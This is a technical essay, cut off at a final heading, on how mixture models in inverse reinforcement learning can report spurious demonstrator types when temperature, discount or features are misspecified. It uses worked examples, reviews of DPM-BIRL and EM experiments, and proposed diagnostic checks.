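# Diagnostic checks for spurious reward clusters in mixture models of demonstrators

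## How a mixture of reward functions can report types that do not exist

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a demonstrator wants from its behaviour. The demonstrator may be a person, an animal or a program. IRL takes trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and infers a reward function, which represents what the demonstrator wants by assigning a number to each state or action. Biologists use IRL to study what drives animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks that are easier to show than to specify.

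The data often come from many demonstrators, who may want different things. A mixture model allows for this by sorting them into clusters, each with its own reward function. The clusters can be interpreted as types of demonstrator, such as those who care about speed and those who care about safety, though some of these types may not exist. Two demonstrators who want the same thing can land in different clusters because one is more careless or impatient than the other, and the model can represent that difference only as a difference in reward.

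### From reward to behaviour and back

An IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how reward leads to action. The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is among the most common:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a;\, r,\gamma)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a';\, r,\gamma)\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function is $r$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. $Q^*(s,a;r,\gamma)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The denominator sums over all available actions $a'$ so that the probabilities add to one. $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, which is the amount of randomness in choice, so a high $\beta$ means few mistakes.

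Suppose a walker is at a fork. The left path gives a reward of 4 immediately, the right path gives 10 two steps later, and the walk ends when the walker receives the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right path is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, which is 4.1 more than the left. The walker goes right 98% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only 60% at $\beta = 0.1$. IRL infers the rewards from the recorded actions. It multiplies the probabilities of all these actions to get a likelihood, and searches for reward functions that make the likelihood high.

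### Adding hidden labels

In a mixture, each trajectory (or each demonstrator) has a hidden label and each label has a reward function, and the fit has to recover both. Early methods required the analyst to choose the number of labels beforehand. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process prior. Its algorithm, DPM-BIRL, is the standard example of this approach.

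Given the cluster labels of all other trajectories, a trajectory's prior probability of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the number of trajectories already there, and its prior probability of starting a new cluster is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. If nine other trajectories form clusters of six and three, and $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new cluster's reward function is drawn from a prior over rewards. The likelihood of the trajectory's actions then reweights these probabilities, so a trajectory that fits all existing clusters badly tends to start its own. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) points out that this construction puts no upper bound on the number of clusters.

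In Choi and Kim's model, only the reward function varies from label to label. All demonstrators share the same confidence parameter, which plays the role of $\beta$, the same discount factor, and the same list of features, which are the properties of states and actions on which reward may depend.

Later methods assign the label differently without changing this much. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) let the label change from step to step within a trajectory. They fitted three reward functions to data from ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth and could identify them as seeking water, going home and exploring. Their model also predicted held-out data better than a rival model, and they take these results to suggest that the mice switch between discrete goals.

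### When two reward functions count as the same

Counting types requires a rule for when two reward functions differ, because many that look different on paper are equivalent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the changes that leave the optimal policy, the best rule for choosing actions, as it was. One can multiply every reward by the same positive number. One can also apply potential shaping, which picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

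$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. The value of every action available there therefore changes by the same amount, so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same. At the fork, for example, the added terms could be a bonus of 4.5 for stepping on to the right-hand path and a penalty of 5 one step later. Discounted at 0.9, the penalty amounts to 4.5, which cancels the bonus and gives the walker no reason to behave differently.

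Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same everywhere, provided the task never ends. If the task can end, adding a constant can change the walker's behaviour, because a bonus for every step would favour the longer path. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires $\Phi$ to be zero at terminal states.

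Rescaling $r$ preserves the optimal policy, but under the softmax rule it changes how often the demonstrator errs, unless $\beta$ changes to compensate. For example, doubling $r$ and halving $\beta$ gives exactly the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stricter result. Two reward functions rank all policies alike, not just the best one, exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and one further operation turn the first into the second. The further operation shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average fixed. This is a sensible standard for sameness, and it gives the two definitions on which everything else depends:

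- A **genuine cluster** is one whose members have a reward function that differs, by this standard, from that of every other cluster.
- A **spurious cluster** is one whose members share their reward function with another cluster and differ from it only in something the model gets wrong.

The definitions concern the demonstrators' true rewards, which can be observed only in a simulation. Members of a spurious cluster may well have something real in common, such as being more impatient than everyone else, and that may be worth knowing about. The cluster is spurious because the mixture model treats this as a difference in what they want.

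In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether different behaviours reflect different rewards. Arora and colleagues visited an onion-processing line and saw workers use two inspection techniques. The workers either picked up a few onions to inspect them or rolled the onions in place, which is faster but less accurate. The researchers modelled each technique with its own set of reward weights. The rollers may care more about speed, but a worker who wants the same things as the pickers would also roll if they overestimated how many blemishes rolling exposes.

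### Why a wrong behavioural model adds clusters

A behavioural model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that behavioural models in IRL are normally misspecified, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would solve much of psychology. In a model with a single reward function, the misfit distorts that function. A mixture can also fit an extra reward function to the misfit, because fitting favours whatever makes the recorded actions probable and the model has no other flexible part to adjust.

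Suppose 99 walkers discount at 0.9 and are in one cluster with the correct rewards, 4 and 10. The hundredth has the same rewards but discounts at 0.5. For this walker the discounted value of the far prize is only 2.5, so it goes left in eight of ten choices. The model fixes $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 1 for everybody. Under the shared reward function, each left turn has a probability of about 1.6%. If the far prize paid 3.2 instead of 10, that probability would be 80%, and the ten choices together would be more than a trillion times as likely. The prior favors the existing cluster by 99 to 1 (with $\alpha = 1$), and there is some further penalty for drawing a suitable reward function, but the new cluster is still much more probable. The model therefore reports a type of walker with little interest in the far prize.

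More data make this error worse, because twenty choices in the same proportions would square the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds unchanged. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes this kind of error from overfitting, which comes from too little data, because misspecification error persists however much data there is. In some mixtures, the number of clusters even keeps growing with the sample size.

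The usual sources of such clusters are these:

- **Temperature.** Demonstrators differ in how noisily they choose, and the model gives them all the same $\beta$.
- **Discount.** Some look further ahead than others, or discount in a way that no single $\gamma$ can describe, as people do when they favour the immediate present.
- **Missing features.** Demonstrators respond to something that the reward function has no term for.
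- **Lapses of attention.** For a stretch the demonstrator acts at random however much is at stake, whereas softmax errors become rarer as they become more costly.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that the softmax model tolerates any error in the temperature parameter $\beta$, but no other error in the behavioural model, including one in the discount, if the aim is to rank policies correctly. A demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ and reward $r$ acts exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ and reward $2r$. This is harmless when fitting a single reward function, but a mixture that fixes $\beta$ at 1 will split demonstrators who share $r$ and differ only in $\beta$ into two spurious clusters, $r$ and $2r$. These clusters are recognisable because one reward is a multiple of the other, though small samples and the prior on rewards will blur the pattern.

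A wrong discount factor leaves no such signature. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that even a tiny error in $\gamma$ rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, and two functions 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated. The shaped fork suggests why. The bonus of 4.5 and the later charge of 5 cancel at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ the charge is worth only 2.5, so the right path gains 2 and the impatient walker prefers it. Data from patient walkers can't be used to distinguish the two reward functions, even though the impatient walker takes opposite paths under them.

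This is a worst-case result over every conceivable reward function, and the paper acknowledges that it might not hold for a narrower class. It shows that nothing in the method prevents a small error in $\gamma$ from doing much damage, but not that such an error usually does.

### Good predictions from wrong rewards

A model can predict behaviour well and still recover the wrong reward functions. Steinhardt makes the main argument for this, first alone and then with Owain Evans, and it counts against Sheng and colleagues' reading of the mice, which assumes that predictive success is enough. A reward function is a latent variable, so it never appears in the data. Fitting the observed behaviour ever more closely leads to the right latent values (under technical conditions) if the model is well specified, but it need not if the model is misspecified. The fitted quantity may then not be the utility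 function, even if it is labelled that way.

Steinhardt gives the example of a model of drink purchases that has no record of the weather, even though shoppers want cold drinks on warm days. The model may attribute this preference to another variable that tracks temperature, or it may estimate utilities that are closer together, so that noise accounts for the variation. A mixture model could also split shoppers recorded in July and shoppers recorded in January into two types with different tastes.

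In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. They fitted her choices with one model that assumes optimal planning plus softmax noise, and another that also allows hyperbolic discounting, in which the present weighs disproportionately against any later time. After six days of waiting, the first model assigns a probability close to 1 to the task being worth less to Alice than the effort. The second never does. When Alice finally does the work, the first model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A mixture of optimal planners fitted to Alice's first six days and those of a colleague who cares just as much but started on the first morning would probably split them into a type that values the task and a type that does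 not.

A second example shows that the wrong model can predict better than the right one. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the plan unfolds would drop its accuracy below 99%.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that, in real life, the details of how someone works would reveal their goal, so the correct model would outperform the others. They answer with a precedent from language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence outperformed models built on grammatical trees, although linguists had good evidence for the trees. This is only an analogy, and how often it carries over to IRL is an empirical question, but it is reason enough not to infer that clusters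 differ in reward just because they predict well. For the mice, good prediction supports the claim that three patterns of behaviour describe the animals well, which is separate from the claim that those patterns differ in reward.

Changing the circumstances helps expose a wrong model. If the person with the boring job is offered a short cut to the goal, the wrong model predicts that they will ignore it. Steinhardt therefore proposes judging latent variables by their predictions across many different situations. This test has a limit, which Steinhardt and Evans illustrate with Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any situation one could devise but may still place no value on it. Comparing predicted with observed behaviour cannot show whether Bob values smoking.

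The analyst also cannot avoid the problem by learning every part of the model from the data. Skalse and Abate's long 2024 paper cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the behavioural model together, with a preference for joint simplicity, always admits degenerate solutions. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when a method learns clusters and rewards at once, it is hard to tell which of the two went wrong. They first group trajectories by similarity of behaviour, then fit a reward to each group. This makes failures easier to locate, but the impatient walker behaves differently from the others and could still end up in a separate group.

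There are four main ways to test the clusters after the fit. A posterior predictive check simulates data from the fitted mixture and compares a statistic, such as how often walkers turn back, with its value in the real data. Held-out prediction fits the mixture without some of the people or animals and measures how well the clusters predict what they do. The parametric bootstrap simulates many data sets from a fitted model with a known number of types, often one, then reruns the clustering method on each and counts the clusters it finds. Sensitivity analysis repeats the fit with other temperatures, discount factors and features, and records which clusters still appear.

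## Simulated gridworlds and highways: recovering known reward types

In a recovery test, the usual test of a clustering method in IRL, researchers write down a few reward functions, simulate demonstrators who pursue them, hide the labels and check whether the method recovers them. Choi and Kim tested DPM-BIRL mostly in this way, and later work has largely kept to their design. The results are good evidence that the method can separate demonstrators with different rewards, but much weaker evidence about spurious clusters, because the simulated demonstrators differ only in reward.

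### How DPM-BIRL sorts trajectories

The model is a recipe by which the data could have arisen:

1. Each trajectory $m$ gets a cluster label $c_m$ from the Dirichlet process prior.
2. Each cluster $k$ gets a reward function $r_k$. Reward is a weighted sum of features, and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. The actions in trajectory $m$ follow the softmax rule for the reward function of its cluster, with the same $\beta$ for everyone.

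Fitting the model means inferring labels and rewards from actions. There are far too many possible groupings to try them all, so DPM-BIRL uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes to the current guess and accepts or rejects each one so that, over a long run, guesses appear in proportion to their probability given the data. DPM-BIRL alternates between changing the labels and changing the rewards.

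To change the labels, it goes through the trajectories one at a time. For each one it draws a proposed label from the Dirichlet process prior, in which $\alpha$ is the weight of a new cluster. If $X_m$ is the trajectory and $c_m^*$ the proposed label, the move goes through with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(X_m \mid r_{c_m^*})}{P(X_m \mid r_{c_m})}\right\}.$$

A move to a new reward function always succeeds if that function makes the recorded actions more probable, and succeeds one time in ten if it makes them a tenth as probable.

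To change the rewards, DPM-BIRL takes each cluster in turn and proposes

$$r_k^* = r_k + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla \log f(r_k) + \tau\,\epsilon.$$

Here $f(r_k)$ is the prior density of the reward function times the likelihood of all the trajectories in the cluster. The gradient $\nabla \log f$ points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest, $\tau$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The proposal thus drifts towards rewards with higher $f$, though the noise keeps it from always following the gradient. Another accept-or-reject step corrects for the drift.

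Neither step changes the discount factor, the features or $\beta$, so if a trajectory fits badly, the sampler can only move it to another cluster or change a reward function.

Choi and Kim also give a rule for inferring the reward behind a new trajectory $X$ once the clusters are in place. For a single sample of the clusters, the estimate is

$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\alpha\,P(X \mid \hat r)\,\hat r + \sum_k n_k\,P(X \mid r_k)\,r_k\Big],$$

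where $n_k$ is the size of cluster $k$, $\hat r$ is the reward function that suits the new trajectory best on its own, given the prior, and $Z$ makes the weights add to one. The full rule pools the sum over many samples. Suppose there are clusters of six and three trajectories, $\alpha = 1$, and the new trajectory has probability 0.02 under the larger cluster's reward, 0.10 under the smaller one's and 0.30 under $\hat r$. The weights are 0.12, 0.30 and 0.30 before scaling, so the estimate is 17% the larger cluster's reward function, 42% the smaller one's and 42% new.

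This rule favors new reward functions. Strictly, the $\alpha$ term should average the likelihood over every reward function the prior allows, and most of those fit badly. Choi and Kim instead use the likelihood at $\hat r$, which saves computation but is close to the highest possible value. If the true average in the example were 0.01, the new reward function would get about 2% of the weight instead of 42%.

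### The earlier EM method

DPM-BIRL's main competitor in these tests came out a year before it. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit mixtures, and the analyst has to supply the number of clusters $K$. The method starts from random rewards and alternates between two calculations. It first computes the probability that trajectory $i$ belongs to cluster $j$,

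$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in X_i} P(a \mid s;\, r_j),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the cluster's current share of the data. It then refits each cluster's reward function to all the trajectories, weighting them by $z_{ij}$, and updates the shares. A trajectory can therefore belong partly to several clusters. As in DPM-BIRL, everyone has the same $\beta$, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set to 0.5.

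When the behavioural model is adequate, surplus clusters can duplicate the others, as one of their experiments shows. On a 5×5 grid with puddles, two experts walked to the same goal, one avoiding the puddles and the other ignoring them. Given 12 trajectories and $K$ set to 5 to allow for spare clusters, EM returned two distinct policies and three copies, because the spare reward functions had no further pattern to fit. An analyst could find and merge the copies by comparing the five policies. A wrong behavioural model leaves a further pattern to fit, so the spare clusters may not be copies.

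In a smaller example from the same paper, one walker takes a shortest path to the goal without stepping in a puddle. This may have been luck, since many shortest paths exist. But a penalty on puddles makes the recorded path more probable, so the maximum-likelihood fit includes this penalty even if the walker doesn't mind puddles. Only more data from the same walker would correct that error.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also had a person drive a simulated car in four styles, ranging from avoiding every collision and staying on the road to hitting every car and not caring about leaving the road. These data did not come from the softmax rule, which makes the test more realistic. However, the same person drove in all four styles, presumably with much the same foresight and attention in each. The researchers set $K$ to 6 and scored the policy that the method produced for a new trajectory. They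 did not report how many distinct clusters the method found.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation that extends the method to continuous data, cites earlier work that used it to discover subtypes of learners in tutoring software. Nobody knows the true number of subtypes there, so an extra cluster would be hard to spot.

### The three experiments

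Choi and Kim began with an 8×8 gridworld in which one move in five fails and sends the demonstrator in a random direction. Each of the grid's sixteen 2×2 blocks is a feature. They drew three reward functions at random, giving each block a one-in-five chance of a nonzero weight between −1 and 1, so about three blocks had nonzero weights in each function. They then simulated 40-step trajectories, varied the number per reward function up to 12, and repeated the experiment on ten random instances.

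The main score is the expected value difference, which measures how much a demonstrator would lose, under their own reward function, by following the policy that is best for the learned one. With few trajectories, DPM-BIRL and EM both clustered poorly and did no better than fitting each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, both did better than the separate fits, and DPM-BIRL beat EM whether EM used three, six or nine clusters.

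The highway has three lanes and slower traffic. Its six features record collisions, lane and speed. One simulated driver prefers to go fast in the left lane without colliding, another prefers the same in the right lane, and a third prefers to go slowly and hit other cars. Each driver contributed three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten data sets. The F-score measures agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is a perfect match.

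| Method | Clusters found (3 true) | F-score | Expected value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each trajectory | – | – | 0.52 |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 2.20 | 0.80 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 3.10 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior on rewards | 3.30 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior on rewards | 3.10 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

EM did worst when it was given the right number of clusters, because it got stuck in poor solutions that grouped different drivers together. Extra clusters helped, and with six available it found about as many as DPM-BIRL did. On new trajectories from the same drivers, DPM-BIRL again lost the least value, 0.30 to 0.32 compared with 0.82 for the better version of EM.

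The averages for DPM-BIRL and their standard errors, 0.15 and 0.10, also imply how often it found too many types. If each run ended with a whole number of clusters, a fourth type of driver must have appeared in three of the ten runs with the uniform prior and in one of the ten with the normal prior. These extra clusters are not spurious by the definition given earlier, since the drivers did not differ in any way that the model gets wrong. They come from the sampler or from having only nine short trajectories. Still, they give a rough baseline for small data sets, where one more cluster than expected is weak evidence of a new type even if the behavioural model is right.

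For *Mario Bros*, the researchers collected three trajectories from each of four players. The expert collects coins and kills enemies, the coin collector avoids killing, the enemy killer avoids coins, and "speedy Gonzales" avoids both. The true reward functions are unknown, so only the players' identities can serve as labels. DPM-BIRL produced five clusters, while EM mixed up the players even after 100 restarts.

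Choi and Kim count one mistake, a coin collector's trajectory that landed in the expert's cluster. They do not discuss another oddity in their table of assignments, where the enemy killer's three trajectories are split between two clusters. Both clusters have a weight of 1.00 on killing enemies, but their weights on coins are −1.00 and −0.42. When the researchers ran a policy for each cluster on 20 random levels, one killed an average of 2.8 enemies per level and the other 1.9, while collecting nearly equal numbers of coins. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that there were five kinds of player, including two kinds of enemy killer who differ in how much they dislike coins. The player may have changed preferences between games, or may just have played one of them less well. The fit cannot distinguish these explanations because the model does not estimate skill.

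### What the simulated demonstrators shared with the model

Choi and Kim assume that trajectories come from an optimal policy, and they describe no other source for the gridworld and highway data. The demonstrators therefore make no mistakes, and all the randomness comes from the environment, when a move fails. The fitted model uses the softmax rule, which allows for mistakes, so its description of behaviour is slightly wrong even here. But it is wrong in the same way for every demonstrator, so it does not favour putting two demonstrators with the same reward in separate clusters.

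The simulated data otherwise match the model. The true rewards are weighted sums of exactly the features that the model uses, and the demonstrators plan with the same discount factor as the fit because it is part of the environment. The paper does not give values for $\beta$, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$, so testing how much the cluster counts depend on them would have to start from the Matlab code that Choi and Kim offer for download.

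Under these conditions, only reward can make two demonstrators behave systematically differently. A method that splits trajectories by any consistent difference in behaviour, whatever its cause, could therefore score as well as one that isolates reward. Mone and colleagues found evidence of this in data from a simulated robot arm that pushes objects, with six types of expert. Ordinary k-means clustering, which groups trajectories by similarity and does not model reward, recovered all six types perfectly when they set the number of clusters to six.

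On the highway, for example, an attempt to change lane at high speed fails 40% of the time. A driver who leaves room for only one attempt before a collision will crash in 40% of cases, and one who leaves room for three will crash in 6.4%. If both dislike crashing equally and the first just discounts the future more steeply, the fit may still treat this as a difference in reward, as with the impatient walker, and produce a reckless type. A high F-score on drivers who all plan alike does not show how often this would happen.

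### How later methods were tested

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) rebuilt Choi and Kim's model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* and tested it on a 10×10 grid with coloured objects, using $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$ throughout. With two reward types and 500 passes, the sampler produced two clusters and sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. After 300 passes, it produced three or four clusters, depending on $\alpha$. In a version that divided the work among 16 processors, small numerical differences made copies of the same cluster look distinct, raising the count to between 16 and 18. An analyst should therefore rule out an unfinished or faulty run before attributing extra clusters to the behavioural model.

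The same paper shows that a sampler can find the right number of clusters but still group the data poorly. Katupilla and Lakshminath report that, with three reward types, the sampler found the right number in every run. However, the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random sorting and 1 for perfect sorting, was only 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another. They attribute this to reward types whose trajectories overlapped too much to separate.

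One later study, *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021), did include data with a single true reward function. It replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and varied the number of true reward functions from one to six. However, all demonstrators with the same reward followed the same optimal policy. For these runs the researchers reported the expected value difference, which does not show how many clusters the method found when there was only one true reward function. In a separate experiment with three true reward functions, the number of clusters it found rose with $\alpha$.

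Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, came closer to testing what happens when the behavioural model is wrong. They generated 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives with a potential-field controller, which steers a car as if goals attracted it and obstacles repelled it, and does not plan to maximise reward. They expected two clusters but got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two large clusters matched the two styles. They attribute the other three to inconsistencies produced by the controller, and see it as a strength that the method set these drives aside and learned from the rest.

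That is reasonable for copying the two main styles, but if the aim is to count the different things drivers want, three of the five types are artefacts, though they hold only a fifth of the data. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the researchers also divided continuous paths into coarse cells, which could itself create inconsistencies. A demonstrator that does not plan also doesn't always add clusters. In an earlier grid test, Rajasekaran and colleagues hand-wrote the two driving styles as rules for choosing actions, and the method found exactly two clusters.

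CoMI-IRL, the behaviour-first method of Mone and colleagues (February 2026 version), provides the clearest case of one goal splitting into two clusters. They tested it on three simulated robots with known types of expert. It found six clusters for the six types of expert on a pushing arm, and an average of 3.3 for the three types on a walking robot. For an arm that reaches towards six targets, it found twelve. Inspection showed that each target had two clusters, one for each direction in which the elbow bent.

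The researchers present the split as a finer description of the data, and it is useful for choosing the arm's posture. They do not count it as an error because their definition of a type covers the strategy as well as the goal. But if the twelve clusters are read as twelve different goals, half are surplus. Imitation scores would not reveal this. Ess-InfoGAIL, a rival method that needs the number of clusters in advance, averaged 0.45 with six clusters and 0.97 with twelve, on a scale where the experts score 1.

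The arm's two postures arose by accident from how the experts had learned. None of these studies deliberately simulated demonstrators with one reward function and different temperatures, discount factors or perceptions, and then counted the clusters. Other researchers have studied such demonstrators without clustering them by reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, infer a separate reward function and a separate $\beta$ for each demonstration. They make each reward function sum to one so a more careful demonstrator cannot be mistaken for one with larger rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a single reward function and demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by different amounts, but the analyst must specify those amounts. *Joint Goal and Strategy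 Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) uses strategy labels to separate a shared task reward from each demonstrator's strategy, and leaves inferring those labels to future work.

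## Survey respondents who differ in noise: varying the temperature

Temperature is the easiest difference between demonstrators to work through by hand. Suppose people choose repeatedly among three options, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for everyone. Careful people choose with β = 2 and careless people with β = 0.5. Under the softmax rule, they choose the options with these frequencies:

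| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (β = 2) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Careless (β = 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

An analyst who fixes β at 1 for everyone and fits a mixture of reward functions will find two clusters. The softmax probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so the careful people get rewards of (4, 2, 0) and the careless people get (1, 0.5, 0). Each set of rewards fits its group's choice frequencies exactly. Twenty choices in the careless proportions are about 15,000 times as probable under (1, 0.5, 0) as under (4, 2, 0), so a small amount of data can separate the groups. The clusters seem to be people who care a lot about the options and people who hardly care, although everyone has the same reward function. The analyst would not discover the mistake by predicting the choices of new people, because the two clusters describe careful and careless newcomers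 equally well.

We can recognize the error because one set of rewards is four times the other, and the two values of β have the same ratio.

### The same thing happens in sequential tasks

In a sequential task, the reward affects behaviour through $Q^*$, which involves planning, so it is less obvious that a change in β is equivalent to a change in the size of the reward. It follows from the Bellman equation, which defines $Q^*$ as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

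$$Q^*(s,a;r) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a';r)\Big].$$

Multiply both sides by a positive number $c$. The largest of several numbers, multiplied by $c$, is the largest of the multiplied numbers, so $c$ can move inside the maximum:

$$c\,Q^*(s,a;r) = c\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} c\,Q^*(s',a';r)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward function $cr$, with $cQ^*$ as its solution. The equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $Q^*(s,a;cr) = c\,Q^*(s,a;r)$. Here $c$ must be positive, since multiplying by a negative number would turn the largest value into the smallest.

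Setting $c = \beta$ confirms that β and the size of the reward are interchangeable even when the demonstrator plans ahead. For example, the walker at the fork discounts the later reward of 10 on the right path to 8.1. The left path is worth 4, so at β = 0.1 the walker goes right 60% of the time. A walker with the same discount factor, but with β = 1 and rewards of 0.4 on the left and 1 on the right, also goes right 60% of the time.

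### When a prior or a norm fixes the size of the reward

A model can absorb temperature in this way only if its rewards can grow and shrink, and many methods restrict their size. A normal prior, like the one Choi and Kim used, makes large weights improbable. When there are few choices per person, the prior pulls (4, 2, 0) towards smaller values, so the clusters may not separate, or may not be exact multiples of each other. With more data, the likelihood outweighs the prior and the clusters are again multiples of each other.

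A norm is a fixed rule about the size of the rewards, and it holds however much data there is. Suppose the analyst keeps β at 1 and requires the best and worst options to be exactly 2 apart, so that only the reward of B is free to vary. The best fit is then (2, 0.11, 0) for the careful people and (2, 1.31, 0) for the careless ones. Because these are not multiples of each other, they look like a real disagreement about B, which the careful people seem to find almost worthless and the careless people seem to like. The spurious cluster is still there, but the analyst can no longer recognise it by checking whether one group's rewards are a multiple of the other's.

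A norm does help if each demonstrator also has their own β, as in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's method. If the rewards must sum to 1, both groups get rewards of (0.67, 0.33, 0), with β = 6 for the careful people and β = 1.5 for the careless ones. The true values of β were 2 and 0.5. The estimates of β depend on the choice of norm, but their ratio is correct.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumed β is wrong. Their new method, QVIRL, estimates a probability distribution over $Q^*$ and derives the rewards from it. They picked four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in gridworlds, then fitted the demonstrations of each kind of expert with each value, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. Their score compared the probabilities that the expert and the fitted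 model gave to the best action.

With little data, QVIRL did best when β was set for a noisier expert than the real one. The effect of a wrong β depended on the number of demonstrations, but overall, setting β slightly too low was safer than setting it slightly too high. Since the softmax likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward, a wrong β can affect these scores only through the prior on the reward's size or through the method's approximations. The gridworld prior constrained that size because it was a normal distribution of fixed width for each state. Each data set had one kind of expert and the method does not form clusters, so the experiment does not show how many spurious types a wrong β would create. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β along with the rewards as future work.

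### How to check for temperature

A sensitivity analysis that refits the mixture with a new β shared by all demonstrators would miss the problem. At β = 2, the example still has two clusters, now (2, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0). If the analyst also halves the scale of the prior, only the units change. The temperature has to vary between demonstrators, which suggests a check in two steps.

The analyst first tests whether the clusters' rewards are proportional. In a one-off choice, this means setting the reward of one option to zero in every cluster and comparing the others. In a sequential task, potential shaping can make equivalent reward functions look unrelated, so it is better to compare how much worse each action is than the best action in the same state:

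$$A_k(s,a) = Q^*(s,a;r_k) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a';r_k).$$

Shaping does not change these differences. If $r_2 = c\,r_1$, then $A_2 = c\,A_1$ everywhere, and a plot of $A_2$ against $A_1$ is a straight line through the origin. The plot should omit states that the demonstrators rarely visited, because the prior largely determines the estimates there.

Estimated rewards are never exactly proportional, so the analyst needs a formal test. The analyst can fit the two-cluster mixture twice, once freely and once with the restriction $r_2 = c\,r_1$, and measure how much the restriction lowers the log-likelihood. If the rewards really are proportional and the sample is large, twice the drop follows a chi-squared distribution. For $n$ options, the free version has $2(n-1)$ reward parameters and the restricted one has $n$, leaving $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For $F$ feature weights, there are $F-1$ degrees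 of freedom. With only two options there are none, because any two clusters that rank the options in the same order are proportional. Both fits should be mixtures, because sorting people into clusters first and then comparing the groups would exaggerate the differences, as the sorting already groups people who chose alike.

The next step is to fix the size of every $r_k$, give each demonstrator $i$ their own $\beta_i$, and refit:

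$$P(a \mid s, i, k) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q^*(s,a;r_k)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q^*(s,a';r_k)\big)}.$$

If two clusters differed only in temperature, they should now merge. A demonstrator who made only a few choices gives a poor estimate of $\beta_i$, so it can be better to let everyone share a small number of temperatures. Researchers who model consumer choice have done this for years.

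### A survey on health reform

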